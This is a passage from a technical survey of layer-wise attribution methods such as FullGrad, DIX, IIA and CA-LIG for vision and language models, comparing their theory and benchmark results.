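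But a table like this has one column per hidden unit, and anyone who wants a single heat map has to add the columns up. The sum is IG at the input, which brings back the cancellation and noise of the lower layers that the hidden layer was supposed to avoid. Enlarging the hidden layer's grid to the size of the image leaves the lower layers out, but it assumes that each position in the grid corresponds to the same position in the image. This assumption is reasonable for a convolutional network, which roughly preserves the layout of the image. It is doubtful for a transformer, where attention moves information between positions, and it has no basis in a fully connected layer, which has no layout.

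## Combining attributions from several hidden layers

Several methods combine scores from more than one layer to get both the reliable weights of a late layer and the fine grid of an early one. Papers tend to call this step "aggregating" whether it adds or averages the scores, but adding and averaging are based on different ideas of what a layer's scores represent.

Adding maps from several layers makes sense when each layer supplies a separate part of the output, and averaging them makes sense when each map already accounts for the whole score. Hidden-layer IG produces maps of the second kind, because its scores add up to the change in output whichever layer we choose. Adding three such maps would count the same change three times. Averaging them keeps the total, which was already correct at each layer, so it can improve only how the scores are spread over the image.

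### Adding the contributions of the biases

The best-known method that adds is FullGrad. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, start from a ReLU network without biases. If we double the input to such a network, every weighted sum and every activation doubles, and so does the output. In general, $f(kx) = k f(x)$ for any $k > 0$. Differentiating both sides with respect to $k$ and setting $k = 1$ gives

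$$f(x) = \sum_i x_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} ,$$

so gradient × input accounts for the entire output without a baseline.

Biases break this rule because they stay the same when the input doubles. Srinivas and Fleuret restore it by treating the biases as extra inputs and scaling them too, which gives $f(kx; kb) = k f(x; b)$. Differentiating this in the same way gives the two sums from the earlier discussion of constant terms, one of gradient × input over the features and one of gradient × bias over the biases. They call the terms of the second sum bias-gradients, and the input gradients and bias-gradients together full-gradients.

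The unit $\text{ReLU}(2x + 3)$ outputs 5 at $x = 1$. Its derivative with respect to $x$ is 2, so $x$ contributes $2 \times 1 = 2$. Its derivative with respect to the bias is 1, so the bias contributes $1 \times 3 = 3$.

Now let $h$ be the output of this unit and put a second layer on top, $y = 3h - 4$. The score is 11, of which 6 comes from $x$, 9 from the hidden unit's bias and $-4$ from the output bias. Gradient × activation at $h$ is $3 \times 5 = 15$, the sum of the 6 and the 9. In any ReLU network, the gradient × activation total at a hidden layer likewise equals the gradient × input total plus the contributions of all the biases up to and including that layer. Moving the attribution up past a layer therefore changes the total by exactly that layer's bias contributions.

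The example also shows why averaging would be wrong here. The average of 6 and 15 is 10.5, which includes the full contribution of $x$ but only half that of the hidden bias, and leaves out the output bias.

Besides the biases that training sets explicitly, networks contain implicit ones. Batch normalisation, for example, subtracts a stored average from each unit's value, and this average acts as a bias. Srinivas and Fleuret found that implicit biases are often much larger than explicit ones. For a smooth nonlinearity, they replace the curve with its tangent at the current input and count the tangent's constant term as another implicit bias. A sigmoid with input 2 has a value of 0.881 and a slope of 0.105, so the input accounts for 2 × 0.105 = 0.21 and the implicit bias for the remaining 0.67. This makes the parts add up to the output for any network, but only because the implicit bias is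 defined as whatever the gradient term doesn't account for.

### A complete explanation that leaves out the input

The one-ReLU function has two biases, which we can call $a$ and $b$:

$$f(x) = a - \text{ReLU}(b - x), \qquad a = b = 1 .$$

At $x = 2$, where the ReLU is off, full-gradients assign the whole score of 1 to the output bias $a$, whereas integrated gradients with a baseline of 0 assign it all to $x$.

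Both results add up to the right total, but they explain different things. IG explains why the score is 1 and not 0, its value at the baseline. Full-gradients describe the linear function that the network computes around $x = 2$, which is the constant 1. Srinivas and Fleuret prefer full-gradients because they don't depend on an arbitrary baseline. But full-gradients don't show which part of the input raised the score, so they satisfy completeness without solving the problem that saturation poses for attribution.

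Srinivas and Fleuret also argue that no attribution to the input alone can do everything people ask of it. One requirement is weak dependence: within a region where the network is linear, the attribution should depend only on that linear function, wherever in the region the input lies. Another is a broad form of completeness, namely that one can calculate the output from the attribution and the input. With $D$ features, the linear function $w \cdot x + b$ has $D + 1$ parameters, while the attribution has only $D$ numbers. Some pairs of different linear functions must therefore share an attribution, which cannot then yield the right output for both. (Strictly, the argument needs an attribution that varies continuously with the parameters, since one could in principle interleave the digits of two numbers into one.)

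IG satisfies completeness, so it must violate weak dependence. Suppose a function equals $x_1 + 3x_2$ when both features are at most 1, and $3x_1 + x_2$ when both are above 1. The inputs $(1.5, 1.5)$, $(2, 2)$ and $(4, 4)$ all lie in the upper region, where $x_1$ has three times the weight of $x_2$. With a baseline of zero, IG gives $(2.5, 3.5)$, $(4, 4)$ and $(10, 6)$, so it attributes more to $x_2$ for the smallest input and more to $x_1$ for the largest. Srinivas and Fleuret call this counter-intuitive. It is less strange given that IG describes the whole path from the baseline, and for $(1.5, 1.5)$ two thirds of that path lies in the region where $x_2$ has the larger weight.

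### Turning bias terms into a heat map

Most full-gradients belong to biases, not pixels, so they don't form a heat map by themselves. In a convolutional layer, though, each filter uses the same bias at every position. Its bias-gradients form a grid, in which each entry is the gradient at that position multiplied by the bias. FullGrad enlarges these grids and adds them to gradient × input:

$$S(x) = \psi\big(x \odot \nabla_x f\big) + \sum_{l} \sum_{c} \psi\big(b_{l,c}\; g_{l,c}\big) .$$

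Here $\odot$ is element-by-element multiplication, $b_{l,c}$ is the bias of filter $c$ in layer $l$, and $g_{l,c}$ is the grid of gradients at that filter's weighted sums. The function $\psi$ takes absolute values, rescales them to between 0 and 1, and enlarges the result to image size. The map leaves out the biases of fully connected layers because they have no position in the image.

After $\psi$ is applied, the sum is no longer exact. Suppose one filter contributes 5 on the left of the image and 0 on the right, while another contributes 0 on the left and $-0.02$ on the right. The true contributions are 5 and $-0.02$, but $\psi$ rescales each grid to have a 1 at its brightest position, so the map gives both sides a value of 1. The size of the bias doesn't matter either, at least in the formula as written, because a filter's bias is the same at every position and the rescaling cancels it.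 The map is therefore a sum of normalised gradient maps from every filter in the network, which Srinivas and Fleuret describe as a vote among the filters. They acknowledge that it only approximates the full decomposition.

The first test of FullGrad, on ImageNet, blackened the lowest-ranked pixels and measured how much the score of a VGG-16 network changed. Removing the highest-ranked pixels had barely distinguished several methods from a random ranking, probably because scattered black pixels create edges that confuse the network, so the test removed the lowest-ranked ones instead. FullGrad did best, changing the score less than Grad-CAM, the input gradient, SmoothGrad and IG. The second test, on CIFAR-100, removed the highest-ranked pixels and retrained a nine-layer network on the altered images. FullGrad again did best, lowering accuracy more than Grad-CAM, the input gradient, IG and a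 variant of SmoothGrad that squares the gradients.

The choice of $\psi$ affects these results. In a test that turns a handwritten 8 into a 3 by deleting pixels, the sign of the attribution matters, and FullGrad did much better when $\psi$ only enlarged the grids, though that version did worse on the two main tests. FullGrad also did better without the rescaling in the pixel-removal test on handwritten digits. Srinivas and Fleuret advise choosing $\psi$ to suit the metric that matters for the application, so part of FullGrad's score comes from matching $\psi$ to the test.

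FullGrad also did less well in a later comparison by another group, on ResNet101 and 50,000 ImageNet images. Its insertion score of 42.68 was better than IG's 39.87 but worse than Grad-CAM's 48.14. Its deletion score, where lower is better, was 14.64, worse than IG (13.49) and Grad-CAM (13.97). Grad-CAM also did better than FullGrad when the researchers removed the lowest-ranked pixels first and recorded how long the model kept predicting the same class. This test was similar to the one in which FullGrad had originally done best, on VGG-16.

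There is separate evidence that biases make attribution harder. *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) compares attributions with the measured effects of deleting parts of an image. In both VGG networks and ResNets, removing batch normalisation and bias terms made the attributions more accurate, and adding depth made them less accurate. This fits the theory because gradient × input is complete in a ReLU network without biases. The result doesn't show that adding bias terms to a heat map corrects the attribution for a network with biases.

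### Averaging maps with a weight for each layer

Rebuffi and colleagues, whose explanation of Grad-CAM's failure at earlier layers came up in the previous section, also tested whether maps from different layers complement each other. They computed a map at each of several layers and combined them with a weight $\gamma_j$ for layer $j$ of $J$. They tried four ways of setting the weights:

- **Feature spread:** average each feature map over its positions and measure how far the result typically lies from its mean over many images.
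- **Classification accuracy:** train a linear classifier on the layer's activations and use its accuracy.
- **Linear:** $\gamma_j = j/J$, so that later layers count for more.
- **Uniform:** the same weight for every layer.

They then combined the maps as a weighted sum, $\sum_j \gamma_j m_j$, or a weighted product, $\prod_j m_j^{\gamma_j}$. The product favours positions where the layers agree. With both weights at 0.5, values of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.5 as a sum but 0.3 as a product, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.5 either way.

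The comparison covered nine attribution methods, including NormGrad and selective NormGrad. NormGrad multiplies the length of the gradient vector at each position by the length of the activation vector there. Selective NormGrad multiplies gradient and activation element by element, drops the negative products and takes the length of the remaining vector. In the cat-and-dog example from the previous section, gradient × activation gives 2 on the cat and $-2$ on the dog, selective NormGrad gives 6 and 0, and NormGrad gives 11.2 and 4.5. NormGrad therefore also marks the dog when we ask about the cat.

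The test was the pointing game on the 4,952 test images of PASCAL VOC 2007. "Difficult" cases are those where the object covers less than a quarter of the image and at least one other kind of object is present. Each cell gives the percentage of hits with the best single layer and, in brackets, the change in percentage points with the best weighted combination.

| Method | ResNet50, all | VGG16, all | ResNet50, difficult | VGG16, difficult |
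|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × activation | 90.2 (+1.0) | 86.4 (+0.5) | 81.9 (+1.9) | 74.5 (+2.9) |
| Selective NormGrad | 87.4 (+1.3) | 86.0 (+0.8) | 77.0 (+2.1) | 72.6 (+1.9) |
| Grad-CAM | 90.3 (+0.2) | 86.6 (−6.0) | 82.3 (+0.3) | 74.0 (−6.2) |
| Gradient, largest absolute value | 83.9 (−0.6) | 86.6 (−3.9) | 70.3 (−0.9) | 66.4 (+1.0) |
| Gradient, summed | 80.0 (−2.6) | 76.8 (+0.4) | 62.9 (−3.4) | 57.9 (+1.5) |
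| NormGrad | 84.6 (−1.1) | 81.9 (−0.1) | 72.2 (−2.0) | 64.8 (−0.2) |
| Guided backpropagation | 82.3 (−1.3) | 75.8 (−1.4) | 67.9 (−4.5) | 53.0 (−1.4) |
| Excitation backpropagation | 84.5 (−1.4) | 77.5 (−1.8) | 71.5 (−0.2) | 57.8 (−1.7) |
| Contrastive excitation backpropagation | 90.7 (−2.1) | 82.1 (−3.9) | 82.2 (0.0) | 67.0 (−1.8) |

Rebuffi and colleagues say that combining layers consistently improves several methods. Gradient × activation and selective NormGrad improved in all four settings, and combined gradient × activation had the highest score in every column of the results table. Across the whole table, however, the weighted combination beat the best single layer in only 13 of the 36 cells, tied in one and lost in 22.

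One possible reason is that earlier layers' maps are less specific to the class, so adding them helps only if the method's maps still differ between classes there. Gradient × activation and selective NormGrad keep a separate gradient for each position, whereas Grad-CAM averages the gradient over positions, and Grad-CAM lost 6 points on VGG16 when its layers were combined. This can't be the full explanation, because combining layers never helped contrastive excitation backpropagation, which subtracts the evidence for other classes and was the most class-specific method in Rebuffi and colleagues' measurements.

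The weights matter as much as the method. These are the changes in percentage points for gradient × activation, relative to its best single layer, when the maps are multiplied:

| Weighting | ResNet50, all | VGG16, all | ResNet50, difficult | VGG16, difficult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification accuracy | 0.87 | 0.42 | 1.84 | 2.91 |
| Feature spread | 1.01 | −2.92 | 1.78 | −6.80 |
| Linear | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.72 | 2.87 |
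| Uniform | 0.32 | −0.25 | 0.83 | 0.52 |

Feature spread is the best weighting for ResNet50 on all images and by far the worst for VGG16. Feature spread depends on the raw size of the activations, which shrinks in VGG16's last two layers even though those layers distinguish the classes best. Raw scale is a poor guide to a layer's importance because it can change without affecting the output, as when rescaling one layer's weights changed only the size of the gradient maps. The linear weighting needs no training and improved the results in every setting.

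For methods whose best single layer was the last one, combining layers therefore gains about half a point to one point on all images and two to three on difficult ones, so using the last layer alone loses little. (For guided backpropagation on VGG16, the best single layer was the input, although the paper says that the earliest layer was never the best.) The pointing game tests localisation, so these results don't show whether combined maps are more faithful.

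Later methods also weight layers. *Winsor-CAM* (2025) computes Grad-CAM maps for every convolutional layer and scores each layer's importance from the Grad-CAM weights. It then limits extreme scores to a percentile the user picks, normalises the scores and uses them to weight the maps. This keeps one layer from dominating, but it doesn't restore the class information that averaging the gradient removed from the early maps. For vision transformers, *SkipPLUS* (2024) recommends leaving out the first few layers when combining maps.

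### Deep Integrated Explanations

Rebuffi and colleagues used a single gradient at each layer. Deep Integrated Explanations, or DIX, uses a path at each layer and then averages the resulting maps. Barkan, Elisha and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Integrated Explanations*, apply it to a convolutional network as follows:

1. Run the image through the network and record the activations $A$ of the chosen layer.
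2. Build a baseline $A'$ by filling each feature map with its own smallest value.
3. Move from $A'$ to $A$ in ten equal steps. At each step, run the upper layers on the intermediate activations $R_n$, compute the gradient of the class score with respect to $R_n$, and multiply it by $R_n$ element by element.
4. Average the ten products and multiply by $A - A'$.
5. Average the result over the feature maps and enlarge it to the size of the image.
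6. Do the same for the last two layers (DIX2) or the last three (DIX3), and average the maps.

Without the multiplication by $R_n$ in the third step, the method would be hidden-layer IG, and each map entering the fifth step would account for the whole change in score. Barkan and colleagues added the multiplication because the maps looked better and scored higher. It makes the result depend on the square of the activations, so, as with RSI-Grad-CAM, doubling a layer's activations and halving the weights above it doubles that layer's scores. The layer's weight in the final average also doubles, unless the implementation normalises the maps first.

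For vision transformers, DIX follows a path from zero to the attention weights. It multiplies these weights by their gradients and then uses rollout, which multiplies attention matrices to trace information back to the image patches.

Barkan and colleagues measured how much each component adds, using 50,000 ImageNet images. Their insertion test starts from a black image, whereas Petsiuk and colleagues started from a blurred one.

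| Method | ResNet101, insertion | ResNet101, deletion | ViT-B, insertion | ViT-B, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG at the input | 39.87 | 13.49 | 35.07 | 17.90 |
| DIX, last layer only | 47.53 | 13.72 | 49.38 | 13.06 |
| DIX, last two layers averaged | 48.09 | 12.84 | 49.51 | 12.62 |
| DIX, last two layers multiplied | 47.13 | 13.59 | 49.27 | 12.85 |
| DIX, last three layers, without the factor $R_n$ | 47.88 | 14.52 | 49.33 | 13.12 |
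| DIX, last three layers averaged | 48.91 | 13.36 | 50.59 | 12.16 |

On ResNet101, the insertion score rises by 7.66 points when attribution moves from the input to the last layer, and by another 1.38 when DIX adds two more layers. The first step gives about 85 per cent of the total gain. The deletion score hardly changes, with 13.49 at the input, 13.72 at the last layer and 13.36 with three layers, and the best result comes from two layers rather than three. On ViT-B, a vision transformer, moving from the input to the last layer gives 14.31 of the 15.52 points gained on insertion.

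Moving to the last layer also introduces the factor $R_n$, so the first step changes more than the layer. The fifth row, which averages plain hidden-layer IG over three layers, helps separate the two effects. Its insertion score on ResNet101 is 47.88, far above that of IG at the input, so most of the insertion gain doesn't depend on $R_n$. Adding $R_n$ improves insertion by 1.03 points and deletion by 1.16, about as much as the extra layers do. Without $R_n$, the deletion score is worse than that of IG at the input.

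Grad-CAM is a stronger baseline than IG. It uses only the last convolutional layer and a single backward pass, yet it scored 48.14 on insertion for ResNet101, above the one-layer and two-layer versions of DIX. DIX3, which used thirty gradient calculations, beat it by 0.77 points. The advantage was larger on ConvNeXt (49.86 to 45.65) and smaller on DenseNet201 (51.58 to 51.09). Barkan and colleagues chose to report two and three layers because those versions had done best in their experiments, which slightly favours DIX.

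Multiplying the maps did worse than averaging them, though Rebuffi and colleagues had found the opposite for the pointing game. Barkan and colleagues explain that multiplication works like an intersection, since a pixel needs a high value in both maps to stand out. That may improve scores on a test that checks only the brightest pixel and lower them on a test that ranks every pixel.

In his master's thesis, also called *Deep Integrated Explanations*, Elisha (2023) calls integration over several layers "instrumental" to faithful and accurate maps. The figures above support a weaker claim, because extra layers improved both scores on both networks, but by much less than moving away from the input did.

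### Iterated Integrated Attributions

*Visual Explanations via Iterated Integrated Attributions* (Barkan, Elisha and colleagues, 2023), from much the same group, uses several layers without averaging their maps. Instead, it nests one path inside another. The two-path version, IIA2, fades the image in from a baseline in ten steps and computes the last layer's activations at each step. It then fades each of these ten sets of activations in from its own baseline, again in ten steps, and computes activation × gradient each time. It multiplies each of the 100 results by how far its activations have moved from their baseline, then averages them to give one map at the last layer. IIA3 adds a third path at the second-to-last layer, which makes 1,000 combinations.

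DIX computes a separate map for each layer from that layer's gradients, then averages the maps. IIA computes gradients only at the last layer. The image and the second-to-last layer affect the result only by changing the activations that reach the last layer. IIA therefore averages the last layer's attribution over many altered versions of what came before it, rather than accumulating contributions from different layers.

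DIX and IIA scores need not sum to the change in the network's output. Consider a network that copies its input, with $h = x$ and $y = h$, baselines of zero and an input of 4. The output changes by 4, and hidden-layer IG assigns $h$ exactly 4. DIX assigns it 8 because it multiplies by the activation along the path. IIA2 assigns it $8/3$ because it also averages over faded versions of the input, most of which produce smaller activations. In DIX and IIA maps, only the order and relative sizes of the scores are meaningful.

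Calculating 1,000 combinations takes less time than one might expect, because the gradients don't have to be computed below the last layer and a GPU can process many combinations at once. If they all fit on the GPU in one batch, Barkan and colleagues estimate that the running time is similar to that of IG or Grad-CAM.

Their ablation study explains the correct class, whereas the DIX study explained the class that the model predicted.

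| What fades in | ResNet101, insertion | ResNet101, deletion | ViT-B, insertion | ViT-B, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image, with gradients at the input (IG) | 37.55 | 13.46 | 35.07 | 17.90 |
| Image, with gradients at the last layer | 44.54 | 15.28 | 45.86 | 16.31 |
| Last layer's activations | 45.38 | 14.36 | 41.66 | 18.19 |
| Image and second-to-last layer | 46.82 | 10.32 | 50.24 | 14.76 |
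| Image and last layer (IIA2) | 48.05 | 12.82 | 50.49 | 13.12 |
| Image and last two layers (IIA3) | 48.53 | 12.16 | 51.26 | 12.38 |

The first two rows are the most useful for judging the effect of moving to a hidden layer, because the image fades in the same way in both. One takes the gradient at the input, and the other multiplies gradient and activation at the last layer. On ResNet101, moving to the last layer raises insertion by 7 points but makes deletion worse by 1.8. Fading the last layer as well as the image improves both scores considerably. The third path in IIA3 adds less, about half a point on insertion for ResNet101.

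The fourth row has the best deletion score on ResNet101 by a wide margin. Barkan and colleagues attribute this to resolution, since the second-to-last layer has a 14 by 14 grid and the last layer only 7 by 7. A finer map picks out a smaller set of pixels, so deleting the top-ranked ones removes parts of the object sooner. On another test, which multiplies the image by the map and measures how much confidence the classifier loses, the same variant did far worse than IIA2, with an average drop of 38.46 per cent against 12.31. In ViT-B, where every layer has the same grid, the last layer did better than the second-to-last on every measure. But IIA3 and DIX3 also improved on ViT-B, so resolution can't be the only benefit of combining layers.

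The two ablation studies report different insertion scores for the method they share. On ResNet101, fading in only the last layer's activations scores 45.38 and DIX with one layer scores 47.53, although as described they are the same calculation. Explaining different classes may account for part of the gap, since that change moved IG's score by 2.3 points, though it moved Grad-CAM's by less than 0.1. The 2.15-point gap is larger than the 1.38 points that DIX gained from two extra layers, so a gain of that size may not hold in a different set-up.

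Grad-CAM again came close to IIA on insertion with ResNet101. With the correct class, it scored 48.22, slightly above IIA2 and 0.31 below IIA3. Both versions of IIA were better on deletion, where Grad-CAM scored 13.63. On ConvNeXt, IIA3 had a larger lead on insertion, scoring 51.45 to Grad-CAM's 46.21.

### What recent papers accumulate

*Attribution for Enhanced Explanation with Transferable Adversarial eXploration* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) accumulates gradients along a path of adversarial changes rather than across layers. These are small changes to the image designed to alter the prediction. The paper's method, AttEXplore++, borrows them from attacks that transfer between networks, because these should reveal features that matter beyond a single model. The method improves the path but still assigns scores to input pixels. In *Splitting & Integrating* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues,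 2025), several of the same researchers also use adversarial gradient attribution to detect inputs unlike the training data. Success at that task would show that the gradients carry useful information about the input as a whole, but not that they rank its pixels faithfully.

*IG-Lens* (2026) directly addresses the distinction between adding and averaging layers' attributions. It divides a single path into one segment per layer, so that the layers' contributions add up exactly to the change in a language model's predicted probability. According to the paper, layer-wise IG and conductance can't do this because each layer's scores already use their own baseline.

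*The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation* found hardly any difference in attribution error between layers, and it questions whether explanations should use earlier layers at all. The paper argues that the choice of layer should depend on what the features represent, and that only the features entering the final classifier contain everything the model has extracted about the image's meaning. On this view, a map from a shallow layer is numerically correct but explains the decision in terms of half-processed features. This is a reason to prefer the last layer, but that layer's grid is still coarse, and methods such as FG-CAM and DIX use earlier layers to refine it.

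## Hidden-layer attribution in transformers and language models

Hidden scores are harder to map back to the input in a transformer than in a convolutional network. Every attention layer computes the new state at each position partly from the states at other positions. After a few layers, the state at a word's position also contains information from many other words, so a score for that state isn't a score for the word.

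A network that classifies the two-word review "not good" might copy information about "not" into the position of "good" in its first layer, then read only that position in later layers. Hidden-layer attribution above the first layer would then give all the credit to the position of "good" and none to the position of "not". These scores are correct for the hidden states, but reading them as word scores would wrongly suggest that the network ignored "not".

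*Towards Interpreting BERT for Reading Comprehension Based QA* (2020) computes integrated gradients at every layer of BERT, with a baseline of zero and 50 steps, and treats the score at each position as the importance of the passage word there. Whether this is reasonable depends on how much information from different words has mixed by that layer.

### How much of a word stays at its position

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, measured the mixing with a gradient. Let $x_i$ be the input embedding of word $i$ and $e^l_j$ the hidden state at position $j$ after layer $l$. The share of word $i$ in that state is

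$$c^l_{i,j} = \frac{\lVert \partial e^l_j / \partial x_i \rVert}{\sum_k \lVert \partial e^l_j / \partial x_k \rVert} ,$$

where the bars stand for the length of all the derivatives taken together. They computed these shares in BERT-base, which has twelve layers, on 408 examples averaging 58 tokens.

| After layer | Median share of a position's own word | Positions where another word has a larger share |
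|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.6% | 0% |
| 6 | 14.4% | 18% |
| 12 | 10.7% | 30% |

Most of the rest came from nearby words, though distant words contributed more in the later layers. An even split over 58 tokens would give each word 1.7 per cent, so in the last layer a position's own word still counted for about six times as much as an average word.

Brunner and colleagues also found that hidden states can usually be matched to their words, even though most of what shapes each state comes from other words. They trained a linear map from hidden states back to input embeddings and looked up the nearest word in the same sentence. This recovered the right word for 93 per cent of positions in the last layer.

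Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, found much less mixing when they looked at one attention block at a time. They split the block's output, which is the rescaled sum of the attention output and the position's existing state, exactly into a vector from the position's own state and a vector from the context, and compared the vectors' lengths. On average, context supplied 18.8 per cent in BERT-base and 16.2 per cent in RoBERTa-base, a close relative of BERT. The figures based on attention weights alone are 97.1 and 95.8 per cent, because those weights leave out the skip connection, which carries most of the old state through unchanged.

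After one layer, a position's own share of its state is about 81 per cent by Kobayashi and colleagues' measure and 31 per cent by Brunner and colleagues'. Part of the gap comes from how the two groups add up the context. Kobayashi and colleagues sum the context vectors and then measure the length, whereas Brunner and colleagues measure each word separately and then add the lengths. If 57 context words each contribute a vector of length 1 in unrelated directions, the sum has a length of about 7.5, but the separate lengths add up to 57. Brunner and colleagues' gradient also includes the feed-forward part of the layer and each word's effect on the attention weights. Their figures probably overstate how much of the state the context determines.

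Even at the smaller figure, if each of twelve blocks replaced 18.8 per cent of the state, only about 8 per cent of the original would remain at the end. This rough calculation ignores the feed-forward parts and any information that returns to its original position. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) proposes Value Zeroing, a score that covers the whole layer, including the feed-forward part. It blanks one token's representation and measures the effect. All these measurements suggest that hidden scores from the first layer or two may be treated as word scores, but scores from the middle of the network need to be mapped back to the words.

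### Decoding hidden scores with the language-model head

Hou and Castanon (2023), in *Decoding Layer Saliency in Language Transformers*, use a component that BERT-like models already have. During pre-training, such a model learns to fill in masked words, and its last part, the language-model head, turns the final state at each position into a probability for every word in the vocabulary. Hou and Castanon apply this head to earlier layers:

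1. Run the text through the fine-tuned classifier and record the states at the chosen layer.
2. Compute gradient × activation for every entry of those states. (They call this Grad-CAM, although it skips the averaging over positions.)
3. Feed each hidden state to the pre-trained head and keep only the probabilities of words that occur in the input.
4. Give each input word the sum, over all positions, of the position's score times the probability of that word there, and discard negative totals.

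In symbols, the score of word $i$ is

$$s_i = \text{ReLU}\Big( \sum_j D_{ij}\, \alpha_j \Big),$$

where $\alpha_j$ is the hidden score of position $j$ and $D_{ij}$ is the probability that the head gives word $i$ at that position. A threshold can limit each position to its few most probable words.

As an invented example, suppose the hidden scores in the "not good" network are 0 at the first position and 4 at the second, and the head at the second position gives "good" a probability of 0.6 and "not" 0.3. "Good" then gets a score of 2.4 and "not" gets 1.2. The remaining 0.4 is lost because the head gave the last 0.1 of its probability to words outside the sentence, so the method doesn't preserve completeness. It also gives two occurrences of the same word the same score.

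It is doubtful that $D$ measures where the information came from. The head is trained to predict the word that belongs at a position, and "not" doesn't belong at the position of "good", however much it changed the state there. A real head might give "not" a probability near zero, in which case decoding would not move the credit. The 93 per cent recovery rate supports this doubt, since it shows how strongly a state identifies its own word, whatever the context contributed. The head was also trained only on the last layer. Hou and Castanon conjecture that it can read the other layers because all layers write into the same feature space.

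They tested the method with hiding and revealing, versions of deletion and insertion that mask tokens and measure accuracy. A low score is better for hiding and a high score for revealing. (The paper's main text describes hiding the lowest-ranked tokens first, but the appendix and the scoring fit the usual order.) SST-2 contains film reviews labelled positive or negative, and AG News contains news items on four topics.

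| Method | SST-2, revealing | SST-2, hiding | AG News, revealing | AG News, hiding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.797 | 0.713 | 0.853 | 0.804 |
| Decoded, best hidden layer | 0.867 | 0.609 | 0.895 | 0.739 |
| IG at the input | 0.804 | 0.756 | 0.897 | 0.661 |
| Random order | 0.748 | 0.770 | 0.829 | 0.841 |

The first two rows use the same model, RoBERTa-base, and moving to a higher layer gives clear gains of 0.070 and 0.104 on SST-2 and 0.042 and 0.065 on AG News. The comparison with IG is less favourable. On SST-2, the IG scores come from a larger model, RoBERTa-large, with only 10 steps. On AG News, IG used RoBERTa-base with 25 steps and beat the best decoded layer narrowly on revealing and by 0.078 on hiding.

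Hou and Castanon picked the best layer, the seventh for SST-2 and the sixth for AG News, by its results on these tests. The choice of layer affects the results. When they decoded the plain gradient on AG News, the sixth layer improved hiding from 0.765 to 0.716, but the seventh did worse than the input on both tests. They didn't compare their scores with hidden scores that skip the decoding step, so we can't separate the benefit of leaving out the lower layers from that of the head.

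Decoding also produced word lists that differ more between classes. About half of the 50 words that IG ranked highest for world news were also in its top 50 for sport, including "Reuters" and "yesterday". The lists from the decoded sixth layer had no overlap. Hou and Castanon count this in favour of their method, because a word that supports two classes doesn't help to tell them apart. But a classifier may well rely on such words, in which case an attribution that omitted them would be less faithful.

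### IG in every block, combined with attention gradients

Mersha and Kalita (2026), in *Explainable AI*, try to follow how attention mixes information between positions. Their method, Context-Aware Layer-wise Integrated Gradients (CA-LIG), computes hidden-layer IG in every block and sums the entries at each position into one signed score. It then takes the gradient of the class score with respect to every attention weight, which shows how much the class score would change if one position attended slightly more to another.

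For each block $b$, the method multiplies the two, averages over the attention heads (the parallel attention units of a layer) and adds the identity matrix $I$:

$$\bar A^{(b)} = \frac{1}{H} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \nabla A^{(b)}_h \odot \text{Norm}\big(R^{(b)}\big) + I .$$

Here $R^{(b)}$ contains the IG scores of the positions, and $\nabla A^{(b)}_h$ contains the attention gradients of head $h$. The identity matrix represents the skip connection. After rescaling each row, the method multiplies the matrices of all blocks, as rollout does and as DIX does for vision transformers. The product links positions in the last block to positions at the input, so it can in principle return the credit in "not good" to "not".

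The full formula also has a blending weight $\lambda$, which Mersha and Kalita set to 1 in all experiments. They describe this as a balance between attention gradients and IG scores, but setting $\lambda$ to 1 removes the separate IG term and leaves only the product above.

Each block's IG scores add up to the change in the class score, but the entries of the final matrix product do not. Before the rescaling, the identity matrix also gives the skip connection the same weight at every position, whereas Kobayashi and colleagues found that the context's share in BERT-base ranged from 1.3 to 61.3 per cent. CA-LIG therefore assumes part of the mixing between positions instead of measuring it.

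On text, Mersha and Kalita compared the highest-ranked words with those that people had marked as reasons for the sentiment of a film review. CA-LIG matched the human choices better than input-level IG, gradient × input and the other methods they tried. This is evidence of plausibility, not faithfulness. They measured faithfulness on images, using a vision transformer and restoring or deleting patches in order of their scores:

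| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| IG at the input | 0.473 | 0.346 |
| Relevance propagation with attention gradients | 0.567 | 0.237 |
| CA-LIG | 0.617 | 0.215 |

CA-LIG beat IG by 0.144 on insertion and 0.131 on deletion. Relevance propagation, which carries scores back through attention with its own rules, achieved about two thirds of the insertion gain and more than four fifths of the deletion gain without computing IG in any block. Much of CA-LIG's advantage may therefore come from using attention gradients, or from going back through attention at all, rather than from layer-wise IG.

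With 50 steps in each of BERT-base's twelve layers, CA-LIG needs about 600 forward and backward passes per text, compared with 50 for IG at the input. Mersha and Kalita have tried it only on encoders, in which every position can attend to every other, not on the decoder models that generate text.

### Grad-ELLM and attention in text-generating models

A decoder model predicts the next token from the state at the last position, and each position can attend only to itself and earlier ones. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) attributes the next token's logit to what the last position receives through attention.

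At a given layer, the attention output at the last position is a weighted sum $o = \sum_i \lambda_i v_i$. The vector $v_i$ is what position $i$ offers, called its value vector, and $\lambda_i$ is the attention weight it receives. Grad-ELLM takes the gradient $w$ of the logit with respect to $o$ and gives position $i$ the score

$$H_i = \text{ReLU}\Big( \sum_c w_c\, \lambda_i\, v_{ic} \Big),$$

where $c$ runs over the entries of the vectors. This is gradient × activation at the attention output, divided among the positions that supplied it. The method adds the scores from a chosen number of layers.

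Because the softmax tends to concentrate the weight on a few positions, Huang and Chan then replace the actual attention weights with looser ones, which they get by rescaling the match scores to lie between 0 and 1. Match scores of 10, 8 and 2 would give softmax weights of about 0.88, 0.12 and 0.0003, but the loosened weights are 1, 0.75 and 0. The second position now has three quarters of the first one's weight, although the model gave it less than a seventh. The attribution scores therefore reflect both the positions the model used and others that resemble them.

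The value vector also comes from a hidden state, so the mixing problem remains. If an earlier layer copied information from "not" into the position of "good" and the last position then read it from there, Grad-ELLM attributes it to "good".

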